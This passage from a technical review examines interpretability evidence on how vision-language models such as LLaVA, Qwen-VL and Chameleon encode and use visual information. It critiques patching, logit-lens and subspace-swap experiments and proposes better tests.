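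Neo and colleagues tested the idea that LLaVA-1.5 summarizes the image in the last row of image tokens and answers from there. They stopped that row from attending to all other image tokens, either in windows of about ten layers or in every layer. If the model relied on such a summary, its performance should have dropped sharply. On their 100 open questions about objects, performance relative to the intact model stayed at 1.00 for every window and when they blocked all layers.

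The two findings differ in more than their method:

| | Basu and colleagues | Neo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise the subject of a picture and recall a fact about it | Name an object, as in "What is on the bed?" |
| Tokens | About the last 36 | The last row, 24 tokens |
| Method | Size of attention contributions | Attention knockout |
| What it measures | What the phrase receives from the late tokens | Whether the answer needs what the last row gathers inside the language model |

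The knockout shows that, at least for naming objects, LLaVA does not depend on a summary that the language model builds in the last row. It does not test what CLIP had already put there, because the block acts only inside the language model. About a third of the late tokens also lie in the row above, which could still gather information. The results are therefore compatible, though the knockout leaves little support for a summary.

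The ablations of object tokens weaken it further. Replacing an object's tokens and their neighbours made most of the open answers wrong, even though the last row was usually far from the object and was left unchanged. Whatever CLIP stores in that row is not enough to name a small object, but it might be enough to recognise a landmark that fills the picture, which is what many of the factual questions require. Replacing the last 36 tokens with averages on those questions would show whether the late tokens are necessary, and replacing all the others instead would show whether they are sufficient.

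### What a bottleneck would prove

Each of these models has at least one bottleneck by design, the activation at the last position after the final layer. Being a bottleneck doesn't show that this activation represents colour as a concept. The same is true of Chameleon's marker, although it is a more interesting discovery because the architecture doesn't require it.

The marker comes before the question, so the same activation must hold enough to answer "What colour is the animal?" and "How many animals are there?" and to write a caption. With the image tokens hidden, Chameleon still scores 0.40 on questions of many kinds, compared with 0.51 originally. Serra and colleagues describe their patching as fine-grained control. It is fine-grained in position, since it changes only one token, but it replaces everything the token holds. The flamingo and the owl probably also differ in colour, pose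 and surroundings, but the prompt asked only for the animal's name.

Hiding and patching the marker can't show whether it holds the animal's class or a small, blurred copy of the photo from which later layers recognise the animal. In either case, hiding the marker would ruin the captions, and patching it would change "flamingo" to "owl". Markers for the same kind of animal are similar, which makes a plain copy unlikely. But this similarity is evidence only that the class is present in the activation, not that the model uses it separately from the rest.

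Patching the marker between photos of a brown and a black cow in the same pose would not show how the marker holds the information. Blurred copies of the two photos would also differ only in the cow's colour, so if only the answer about colour changed, the choice of photos could be the reason.

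## Visual information that can be decoded but does not change the answer

Researchers can decode an animal's class from Chameleon's end-of-image marker, and patching the marker changes which animal the model names. Other activations are just as readable but seem to have no influence on the answer. Researchers have decoded the right answer from models that then gave a wrong one, and have overwritten readable activations without changing the output. Several conclude that models encode visual information but fail to use it. That conclusion is justified only if the experiment could have detected such use, and some of the published experiments could not.

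### Words at the image tokens

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5. In 170 COCO photos of large objects, about half as wide and a third as high as the picture, they counted the object's positions at which its name scored higher than any other word. In each photo's best layer, these made up 23.7% of the object's positions on average. The best layer averaged 25.7 of 33 (33 presumably counts the input as well as the 32 layers). In Qwen2-VL-2B, tested on 253 photos, the share averaged 6.5% and the best layer averaged 25.1 of 29.

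Choosing the best layer separately for each photo raises these figures, since no single layer can do better on average. However, a position can yield a word that fits the object but isn't its name. For example, some tokens on a patterned sweater gave "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross".

Neo and colleagues were surprised that the method works, because LLaVA was never trained to predict words at the image positions. The method may work because the language model applies the same weights at every position. Those weights learned from text to turn an activation into a prediction of the next word, and they may do the same to an image token whether or not any later position uses the result.

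Wu and colleagues could delete all of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens from about layer 16 onwards without reducing accuracy on general questions, so the words that the logit lens decodes from those tokens around layer 26 appear too late to be needed for those answers. Naming an object may depend slightly on these words, since hiding the object and its surroundings from the last position in layers 21 to 31 made 11 of 100 answers wrong. But the same knockout did more damage in layers 15 to 24, which mostly come before the layers where the names are easiest to read. The last position may therefore take up the information in a form that the logit lens doesn't translate into the object's name.

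The logit lens can also miss information that is present. *LatentLens* (2026) describes image tokens by finding the pieces of text whose activations are most similar to theirs. On one patch of a church tower, it gave accurate descriptions at all layers, such as "large tower with clocks", while the logit lens gave interpretable words only at a late layer. The logit lens also tends to show what might come next, such as "potato" for a token that LatentLens described as "couch".

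Neo and colleagues found that some background tokens in a photo of apples could be decoded into number words, possibly referring to the number of apples. Replacing those tokens with the average vector did not change the model's description. The number words could also still be decoded at the same positions, and the researchers suggest that they may be an artefact of the language model's processing.

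The number words remained even though the replaced tokens no longer held anything about the photo, so the language model must have computed them from other tokens. This ablation could not test whether the model uses the number words, because the researchers replaced the tokens before the first layer and later layers added the numbers at those positions before the model wrote its description. A proper test would replace the tokens at the layer where the numbers appear.

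### Wrong answers with the right evidence in the image tokens

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model answers wrongly even though its image tokens contain the evidence for the right answer. It tests LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 crowded photos.

Their method also uses the logit lens, but it compares the right word with other words of the same kind rather than with the whole vocabulary. For the brown cow, it computes at each layer what share of the other colour words rank below "brown" at the tokens on the cow. A small classifier combines these shares across layers to decide whether the evidence for "brown" is present. A second classifier checks whether the model's activations distinguish the cow from its surroundings. Together, the two classifiers separated true from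 false attributes with an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The classifiers make mistakes, so the researchers also derived a lower bound by adding noise to the object:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence found} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{no evidence found after adding noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

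Here $\mu$ is the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. For LLaVA, the classifiers found no evidence in 15.6% of errors, and the published bound implies that noise raised this share to about 69%. If the classifiers also find no evidence at least 69% of the time when it is truly missing, then it is missing in at most 15.6 / 69 of the errors, or about 22.5%. The lower bound on $\mu$ is therefore 77.5% for LLaVA, and it is 61.0% for Qwen.

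The assumption behind the bound may not hold. In a clear photo, the classifiers might find evidence for "wood" at a table whose material can't be seen, because most tables are wooden. Noise hides the table as well as its material, which removes this clue. The classifiers would then find no evidence more often in noisy photos than in clear photos where the material can't be seen, and the true share could be below the bound.

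Veikherman and colleagues then increased the attention from all text tokens to the object's image tokens in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which they had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the classifiers detect something relevant to the answer. However, the intervention also indicates which object the question is about, and most of the errors with evidence remained. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) similarly reports higher accuracy in several model families, including LLaVA, after highlighting the relevant image regions.

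Solving the same task without the language model can also show that a model misses available information. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared multimodal models with a direct readout of their image encoders on six tasks that depend on vision, such as judging depth or choosing which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The models did much worse than the readout and often scored near chance.

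Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder itself, so the researchers concluded that the information was preserved. Adding trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. Further training of the language model helped more than further training of the encoder or the projector, so the language model can learn to use the information it receives.

This is good evidence that the models do not use information that is present. This case may differ from the cow's colour, though, because the answer depends on a comparison. A readout can compare the vectors at two points and pick the most similar pair, but the language model would have to make this comparison itself, and it may never have learned to. In that case the tokens would hold everything needed to work out the answer, but no part of the model would have computed it yet.

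### Patching errors on POPE

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Genpei Zhang (2026) decoded the answer itself. Zhang collected 200 errors from each of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on the adversarial version of POPE, which has questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" He applied the logit lens to the last position and counted the right answer as encoded if it was the top word in at least one middle layer (layers 12 to 24 for LLaVA).

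He sorted the errors using this result and each model's general tendency, which he took to be "yes" for LLaVA and "no" for the other two:

- In *prior override*, the wrong answer matches the model's tendency.
- In *encoded but disconnected*, it goes against the tendency, and the right answer is decodable.
- In *perception failure*, it goes against the tendency, and the right answer is not decodable.

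| Model | Right answer decodable | Prior override | Encoded but disconnected | Perception failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 52 | 148 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 158 | 18 | 24 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The figures for InternVL3 contradict each other, because if the answer was not decodable in 100 of 200 errors, it was decodable in at most 50% of them. Qwen's figures have a smaller mismatch of the same kind. Zhang notes that the proportions depend on the range of layers, which may explain the difference.

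The categories also depend heavily on which answer each model is assumed to favor. LLaVA wrongly answered "no" 148 times and Qwen 158 times, and in nearly all these cases "yes" was decodable in the middle layers. Zhang classifies LLaVA's errors as disconnected and Qwen's as overridden only because he assumes LLaVA tends to say "yes", even though most of its errors here are wrong "no" answers.

The decoded "yes" may not be based on the picture. Zhang reports that the right answer was decodable in 95 to 100% of the errors where the model said "no", but in fewer than 5% of those where it said "yes". The same pattern would appear if the middle layers gave "yes" for almost every question, because "yes" is right only when the object is present. Decoding the middle layers on correctly answered questions about absent objects would show whether this is the case.

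Zhang tested whether the decodable answer influences the output by copying activations into runs where the model had answered wrongly. The activations came from donor runs that the model had answered correctly and whose correct answer was the opposite of the correct answer in the run with the error. For example, if the model said there was no dog in a photo that contained one, the donor run could be a question about a chair in a photo without chairs. The patch succeeded if the model then said "yes" to the dog question. Zhang patched one layer at a time at the first position of the prompt, the last image token or the last position.

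No combination of layer and position flipped any answer in 50 pairs for LLaVA or 44 for Qwen. For InternVL3, the best combination flipped one of 50. Zhang concludes that the decodable answer is not causally active. But the samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the flip rate extend to 7.1%, 8.0% and 10.6% respectively, so each combination could still have a modest effect.

The choice of donors is a bigger problem. The donor's correct answer is "no", which is also the wrong answer the model was already giving about the dog. If the later layers used the patched activation, they would get "no" from it and the output would stay the same. We should therefore expect no flips whether or not the model uses the activation. Zhang chose such donors because one with the answer "yes" might transfer its own answer. That concern is reasonable, but a transfer would at least show that the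 model gets the answer from that activation.

Patching was also unlikely to affect the answer at two of the three positions. The first position has nothing before it, so its activation is the same for every photo and patching it changes nothing. The last image token is only one of hundreds, so patching it alone would probably have little effect.

Zhang also patched single attention heads and again found almost no flips in LLaVA and Qwen. (He gives the number of patched runs for Qwen as 12,600, but the factors he lists multiply to 100,800.) In InternVL3, head 2 of layer 20 was an exception. Patching it at the last position corrected 13 of 50 answers. He repeated this on a new sample of 50 with several controls:

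| What he patched | Answers corrected, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 2, output from the donor | 16 |
| Layer 20, head 2, random noise of the same size | 7 |
| Layer 20, head 2, zeros | 5 |
| Layer 20, head 3, output from the donor | 0 |
| Layer 19, head 2, output from the donor | 3 |

This head clearly affects the answer, but probably not by passing on the answer that Zhang decoded. It directs 96% of its attention to its own position and 0.3% to the image tokens, and its output does not decode to "yes" or "no". A yes/no question has only two answers, so any disturbance that flips a wrong answer corrects it. Replacing the head's output with noise or zeros also corrected wrong answers, and the difference between noise and the donor's output could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

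In another experiment with the same ambiguity, Zhang added the word scores decoded at layer 12 of LLaVA to the model's final scores. This corrected 122 of 142 disconnected errors and none of 51 overridden ones. But the model had wrongly answered "no" in every disconnected error and "yes" in every overridden one, so anything that pushes it towards "yes" would produce this result. Zhang does not claim that the method improves overall accuracy.

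He limits his negative result to patches of whole activations and whole heads. He would consider the question open again if a finer method, such as patching only the path between two components, flipped at least 15% of answers. Such a method could find an effect that these patches missed. With the same donors, though, it would still deliver the wrong answer, only more precisely, so changing the donors should come first.

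### When the picture contradicts what the model knows

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 493 photos with altered colours, such as a blue banana. A model that calls the banana yellow may have failed to register the blue, or it may have registered it and then followed its prior knowledge. At the final layer, the colour shown in the photo scored higher than the usual colour in 91% of cases for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 58% for InternVL2-8B.

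Linear probes trained on the activations of the seven smaller models reached an AUROC of 0.94 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and at least 0.86 for every model within the first tenth of the layers. The probes' confidence was about the same whether or not the model went on to follow the picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it averaged 0.653 when the model did and 0.650 when it didn't.

The researchers acknowledge that the probes may respond to something that merely correlates with the colour, such as traces of the editing. They also measured the strength of encoding as the distance between the activations for the altered and the normal photo, with less uniform results. For most models, this distance was similar in successes and failures, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B it was 20% larger in successes (p = 0.002). Weak encoding may therefore contribute to that model's errors, although there were only 33 failures. In the 13B version,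 the distance was larger in failures.

Across the seven smaller models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap between the two colours' final-layer logits, but only 0.20 with the strength of encoding. However, success here means that the altered colour has the higher logit at the final layer, so the first correlation follows almost by definition.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used interchange patching on 100 colour examples per model to test what determines the answer. They ran the model on the blue banana and copied in activations from the run on a normal yellow one. They patched near the layer where "blue" starts to outrank "yellow" at the last position, which was layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows how many of the 100 answers changed from the altered colour to the usual one.

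| Model | All positions | Image tokens only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |

Patching the last position alone changed 0 or 1% of the answers.

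Patching all positions would give the same numbers at any layer, because once every position holds the activations from the yellow banana, the remaining layers repeat the run on the yellow banana exactly. The numbers are therefore not evidence that the chosen layer matters, although the researchers interpret them that way. They measure only how often the model names different colours for the two photos, but they are still useful as a maximum for the other columns. Patching only the image tokens retains between 97 and 101% of this maximum in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, but 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 81% in InternVL2-8B.

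At the patched layer, the last position already has a readable preference for "blue", but this preference does not decide the answer. Replacing the activation there with one from the yellow banana removes the preference, yet the model still outputs "blue" because later layers read the colour again from positions that still hold it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that patching the last position does not work in multimodal models. But it must work in late layers, and Salazar and colleagues did change answers this way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also patches the last position, but keeps the image fixed and changes the prompt, so that one run should output the colour in the picture and the other the usual colour. This patch can transfer the choice between the pictured and usual colours as well as the colour word itself.

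The column for text positions does not show that text carries no visual information in general. "What color is the banana?" asks for a property of one object and lists no options, so it resembles recognition in the swaps by Salazar and colleagues, where the answer also followed the image tokens. In those swaps, the answer to a question about relations followed the question tokens, so patching the text positions on such a question should flip many answers. The dataset also contains 727 size comparisons, which might have shown this difference, but the researchers patched only the colour examples.

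The results also support the idea that models need the image tokens for longer when the question lists no options. Swapping the image tokens at layer 12 in LLaVA and at about layer 18 in Qwen still changed most answers, whereas Bhutani and colleagues found that answers to four-option questions no longer depended on the image tokens after about layer 10 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and about layer 14 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

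In Qwen2-VL-7B, 25 of the 82 flips disappeared when the researchers patched only the image tokens, and patching only the text positions flipped no answers. If the model still answered "blue" in those 25 cases, then information about the blue banana in either the text positions or the image tokens was enough on its own to produce that answer.

Finally, the researchers tried to strengthen the visual signal. They averaged the difference between activations for altered and normal photos and added it at all positions. The best gains on 293 new photos were between 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points, and a more selective version reached 3.8. In InternVL2-8B, the method worked best at layer 3 and had almost no effect at the layer where the two colours compete. This is somewhat at odds with the claim that encoding is not the problem, although the researchers argue that activations are easier to influence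 in early layers. An average over many altered colours also cannot represent a specific colour such as blue, and may instead signal that the object looks unusual.

### Why a patch may have no effect

Suppose a researcher decodes "brown" from the question token "animal", replaces its activation with one from a photo of a black cow, and the model still answers "brown". There are three possible explanations. The model may not use the colour stored at "animal". It may use it, but also have copies elsewhere that are enough to produce the answer. Or the intervention may have failed to replace the colour, for example because the researcher patched a layer before the colour reached "animal", or because later layers wrote it there again.

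Different follow-up experiments can separate these explanations:

| Follow-up | Colour not read from "animal" | Read, but other copies suffice | Wrong layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch "animal" in all layers at once | No effect | Answer may stay the same | Answer changes |
| Measure the logits of "brown" and "black" | No shift | Usually a shift | No shift |
| Patch the other copies, first without "animal" and then with it | "Animal" adds nothing | "Animal" adds to the effect | "Animal" adds nothing at this layer |

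To test recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B, Salazar and colleagues patched the question tokens in all layers at once, so a wrong choice of layer cannot explain why the answer did not change. The object's name in those tokens therefore seems to serve only as a fallback. By contrast, patching the last position at a middle layer failed because later layers supplied the colour again. Redundant copies of the information most likely explain the 25 answers that did not flip in Qwen2-VL-7B.

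Zhang's null result on POPE belongs with the interventions that did not test whether the model uses the decoded information, because even an intervention in a suitable place cannot change the answer if the donor carries the answer that the model already gives. A researcher could avoid donors by working within a single run. For a question that the model correctly answers with "yes", they would find the middle layer where "yes" is readable at the last position and remove only the component of the activation that favours "yes" over "no". If the model uses that component, removing it should shrink the gap between the two final logits more than removing a random component of the same size does. Removing the component in all the middle layers at once would keep later layers from restoring it.

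## Testing whether what is passed on is a concept

Patching a whole activation transfers colour, shape, texture and position together, so a changed answer can't show whether the model uses colour as a separate variable. Choosing two photos that differ only in colour doesn't settle this either, as with Chameleon's marker.

A stricter test is to swap only the part of the activation thought to hold the colour, and to predict the model's answers to several questions beforehand. Nobody seems to have run the whole test on LLaVA or BLIP, though two studies of spatial position come closest.

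### Causal abstraction

The theory behind such a test comes from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*. For a short, readable program to be a faithful description of a neural network, both must give the same answers, and changing a variable in the program must have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

For pictures of a single coloured shape, the program could have three variables: the colour $C$, the shape $S$ and the question $Q$.

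$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } Q \text{ asks for the colour} \\ S & \text{if } Q \text{ asks for the shape} \end{cases}$$

An alignment states which part of the network corresponds to $C$. The researcher then picks two inputs, a base and a donor, and makes the same change twice. In the program, $C$ takes the value it has for the donor. In the network, the aligned part takes the activation it has for the donor. The share of cases in which both then give the same answer is the interchange intervention accuracy:

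$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{network's answer after swap } n = \text{program's answer after swap } n\right]$$

If the base and donor are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the alignment gives a meaning only to activations that some real input produces, so a vector that no image could cause has no counterpart in the program.

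The aligned part need not be a set of single neurons. A network may spread colour over thousands of numbers that also encode other things. Distributed alignment search deals with this by rotating the activation into new coordinates, swapping $k$ of them, and rotating back. The result is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where $P$ projects onto the chosen $k$-dimensional subspace. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. In the standard version the researcher has to try different values of $k$ by hand, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. That study uses a variant that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

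The search optimises the score being reported, so that score has to be measured on new pairs of inputs, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. An activation in the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 has 4,096 numbers, so even a single direction gives the optimiser 4,096 values to adjust. With a few hundred training pairs, it could find a direction that works only for those pairs.

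The test can fail even when the subspaces are large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carry digit in written addition. In two versions of a text model, the learned subspaces took up 52.2% and 51.3% of the activation, but swapping them on new problems produced the exact predicted sum in only 1.6% and 12.5% of cases, respectively.

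### A red square and a blue circle

Suppose the base image shows a red square and the donor shows a blue circle in the same place. A search on other drawings has found a subspace at the shape's image tokens that might encode the colour. The researcher replaces only the base image's values in this subspace with the donor's, then asks LLaVA about the result. LLaVA's image tokens don't depend on the question, so the researcher can reuse the same patched tokens for every question.

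| Test | Colour used as a concept | Colour only passes through |
|---|---|---|
| "What colour is the shape?" | Blue | Blue |
| "What shape is it?" | Square | Often circle |
| "Is the shape red?" | No | Unpredictable |
| Donor is a red circle | No answer changes | The shape may change |
| New images and wordings | Same results | Results hold mainly for the training images |
| Random subspace of the same size | Little or no effect | Effect of similar strength |

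The colour question, which most patching studies ask, has the same answer in both columns. The shape question is more informative. If the swap also changes the model's answer from "square" to "circle", the subspace holds a description of the whole object.

"Is the shape red?" guards against mistaking an upcoming answer word for a colour variable, a risk mainly at the last position.

The test needs images with new combinations of colour and object because the model might represent red differently in different objects. If it had one pattern for red squares and an unrelated one for red circles, a subspace learned on squares would fail on circles. The model would then represent colour separately for each kind of object, without a general variable for colour.

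A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one because the rotation can only find a variable stored along linear directions, and Geiger and colleagues warn against assuming that networks store everything this way. They also allow for non-linear transformations, although a more flexible search finds more accidental solutions.

### A subspace that works for the wrong reason

A learned subspace can pass most of the tests in the table without holding anything that the intact model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when the subspace combines two directions, both of which are necessary. One varies with the concept, but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies in normal use but would change the output if pushed to an unusual value.

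For example, suppose a coordinate $u$ is −1 for red and 1 for blue, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate, $w$, is 0 for every ordinary image, though setting it to 1 would make the model answer "blue". For ordinary images, the model gets the colour from elsewhere.

| Intervention | Activation $(u, w)$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red image, no intervention | (−1, 0) | Red |
| Swap $u$ only | (1, 0) | Red |
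| Swap $w$ only | (−1, 0) | Red |
| Swap the whole activation | (1, 0) | Red |
| Swap the diagonal direction | (0, 1) | Blue |

The last row follows from the formula above. The donor differs from the base by (2, 0), which projects onto the diagonal as (1, 1). Adding this projection to the base, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The swap has therefore turned an unused difference into a change along $w$.

This false colour subspace would give the right result for a donor of the same colour, because the difference would be zero. It need not affect the shape, and it could work on new images. Two further checks show that it is false. Swapping the whole activation has no effect, although this moves everything that the diagonal swap moves, and the patched value of $w$ lies outside the range that real images produce.

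The illusion can also occur in subspaces with more than one dimension. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, large activation spaces are likely to contain weakly active directions, and adding irrelevant dimensions to a misleading direction gives a misleading subspace of any size.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition also applies to explanations that most people would accept, and that the illusions found in practice come from how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. In geometric terms, the first objection is that almost any direction can be split into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, so finding such a split doesn't prove that the direction is misleading. The example above was misleading because $w$ never varied in real inputs.

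The practical advice is much the same whichever side of the disagreement is right. A subspace swap is more trustworthy if swapping the whole activation also changes the answer and if the patched values occur in normal runs.

### Moving an object by changing its name

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the location part of the activation at an object's name in the question. They computed that part by averaging rather than by searching for a subspace.

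They placed rendered objects on random natural backgrounds, at each of 16 places in a 4 by 4 grid, and made 86,400 images in this way. For each one they recorded the activation at the object's name, $\phi^{(o)}(i,j)$, where $o$ is the object and $(i,j)$ its place. The location vector is what remains after subtracting the average over all places and then averaging over $N$ objects:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{o} \left( \phi^{(o)}(i,j) - \bar\phi^{(o)} \right)$$

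The subtraction removes what the word "dog" contributes regardless of the dog's position, and averaging over objects removes what is specific to dogs. The researchers call the result a spatial ID. In the middle layers, the 16 vectors themselves roughly formed a grid, although in some models the horizontal and vertical directions were strongly correlated.

They then used real COCO photos and asked questions such as whether one object was to the left or right of another. They added the vector for one place at the object's name and subtracted the vector for the mirrored place. If the model uses location information from that position, its preference between the two answers should reverse. Across 11 models, the preference reversed in a median of 64.6% of cases (64.4% according to the caption of the results figure). Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%.

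The effect clearly depends on the direction of the vector, and vectors from artificial scenes worked on photographs. But the intervention was very strong. Kang and colleagues scaled the location vector to five times the length of the activation it was added to. They write that subtracting the mirrored vector keeps the total length about the same, but subtracting a vector that points the other way makes the sum longer. If the 16 vectors form a regular grid and both the added and subtracted vectors were scaled, the net change for a position at the left or right edge is between 7 and 9.5 times as long as the original activation. No photo produces such a vector, so it has no clear meaning under the theory. Noise of similar strength reversed almost a third of the preferences, which also suggests heavy disruption.

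Averaging protects the result from the simplest form of the subspace illusion, because a dormant direction that never varies with location contributes nothing to the average difference, however much the researchers scale the difference.

The vector might also hold the word "left" rather than a place, since the activation of "left" lies closer to the vectors for places on the left. But the same vector also changed answers about distance. Moving the first object to the right made "far" more likely and "near" less likely when the other object was on the left, and had the opposite effect when the other object was on the right. A vector that only promoted the word "right" wouldn't explain this. The model must have compared the new location with that of the other object.

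There is also some evidence that the vector changes only location. In LLaVA, horizontal steering did not affect answers about above and below, nor did vertical steering affect answers about left and right. Depth was less separate from vertical position, since the vectors that made "above" more likely in LLaVA-1.5-7B also made "front" more likely. Kang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model handles depth through position in the flat picture. They don't report whether the steering changed answers about an object's colour or kind.

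The intervention works best at the object's name, but it also works elsewhere. The researchers also took location vectors from the words "left" and "right" in the question and compared the combinations. The table shows each combination's steering score, presumably the percentage of preferences that reversed.

| Model | Taken from and added to object names | Taken from object names, added to "left" and "right" | Taken from "left" and "right", added to object names |
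|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 81.2 | 48.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 72.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 |
| LLaVA 7B | 46.3 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA 13B | 48.3 | 15.3 | 19.4 |

Even in the best position, fewer than half of LLaVA's preferences reversed. A separate experiment, in which Kang and colleagues gave LLaVA the correct location vectors for artificial scenes, raises a similar doubt. Adding the vectors at layer 1 raised accuracy by 13.4%, but adding them in the middle or later layers had little effect, even though steering worked best in the middle layers. The researchers take the gain at layer 1 as evidence that LLaVA's image encoder had supplied wrong locations. But if the location at the name determined the answer in the middle layers, correcting it there should also have helped.

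To test the effect of wording, they extracted the vectors again with the question "Is there an x or y in the image?", which doesn't ask about location. The new vectors clustered with those from the spatial question, and changing the size of the objects also made little difference. This shows that location is present at the object's name even when the question doesn't require it, but not that steering works equally well with other wordings.

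In one experiment on colour, they used pairs of images with two objects in the same places but with opposite colours, and swapped activations between the two runs. Across 100 images, swapping middle-layer activations at the colour words in the question influenced the answer much more than swapping those at other words. In their detailed example, swapping the activations at the object's name, "backpack", had no effect. They suggest that a colour word's activations store the location of that colour in the image, and that the model matches this location with the object's.

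If so, colour and location are connected in a surprisingly indirect way. But these swaps moved whole activations, so "red" might instead hold the fact that the backpack is red. Adding the backpack's location vector to the word "red" would test the idea directly. If the idea is right, the model should then call the backpack red, whatever its colour in the picture.

### Changing the order and keeping the colours

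Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, intervened on the image tokens in five models: two sizes of Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. A typical drawing shows a red, a green and a blue square in a row, and the model has to complete "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

The original drawing has a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, and the donor drawing has them exchanged. The researchers replaced the tokens from the red square's side of the original with those from the red square's side of the donor, and did the same for blue. Every slot in the sequence still holds the same colour as before, so only the position information that the image encoder added to the vectors should differ.

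If the model reads that position, it should now answer "blue". Qwen2-VL-7B did so when the swap was at the input or at any layer up to roughly layer 23 of 28. The result held for other shapes, pictures of objects and composite photographs, with 100 pairs per setting. The smaller Qwen2-VL and Gemma behaved similarly, though Gemma did not change its answer when the squares were stacked vertically and the swap was at the encoder's output.

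These experiments swap whole vectors, but the image pairs hold colour constant and separate it from position better than most patching experiments. Cui and colleagues measured the average probability of the predicted answer instead of counting exact matches, which makes their score a graded version of interchange accuracy. They did not ask other questions about the patched drawings, such as how many squares there are, so the claim that only the position changed depends on how they built the images.

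The swap failed when they exchanged only the tokens on the squares, but worked when they exchanged vertical strips containing the squares and the background above and below them. This differs from the ablation results for object identity, where most of the information was in the tokens on the object and right beside it. Consistent with the swap results, a probe trained to read the order from the squares' tokens also read it from background tokens in the same column.

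The number of tokens swapped may explain part of this difference. In Qwen2-VL, the image has 12 by 12 tokens, a square covers 4 of them, and a strip is 4 tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the image, the successful swap replaced 96 of 144 tokens, compared with 8 for the squares alone. Swapping only the background parts of the strips would show how much the background contributes.

To test whether the language model could work out the squares' order by itself, Cui and colleagues removed information about the order from the image tokens. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square that had been alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60% (guessing would give 33%). Swapping only the squares' tokens now changed the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The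 language model had apparently inferred the order from the tokens' positions in the sequence. Cui and colleagues call this a backup mechanism, which is a fallback route in this report's terms.

Pixtral was an exception. Strip swaps had an effect only in layers 8 to 17, where the fallback also appeared, so Pixtral seems to construct the order in its language model from the start. It also solved only 55% of the questions about squares, and the researchers had just 50 pairs for it.

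They also patched the last position, using a donor with different colours and a question about the opposite side. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching layers up to 19 had no effect. Patching layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour on the opposite side of the original drawing, and patching later layers made it name the donor's answer. The content of the activation thus changed across layers from something like "the one on the right" to a particular colour.

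This rules out the possibility that layers 20 to 22 already held the answer word. It doesn't prove that they held a position taken from the picture, because the donor's question also contained "to the right of". The patch may have carried this phrase, and the later layers could then have looked up the square on the right as usual. The strip swaps don't have this problem, because the question stays the same.

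### Adding order to photographs

For natural images, Cui and colleagues took the directions that their probes used to read positions and added them to all image tokens. They tested this on COCO questions that the model had answered incorrectly. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it with the options in both orders. The table shows the percentage of errors corrected for each way of choosing the intervention's strength.

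| Choice of strength | Qwen2-VL-2B, position | Qwen2-VL-2B, random | Gemma-3-4B, position | Gemma-3-4B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value for each question | 54.5 | 13.1 | 40.2 | 9.6 |
| One value for all questions of a kind | 42.6 | 13.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
| One value, tested on held-out errors | 34.6 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 11.3 |

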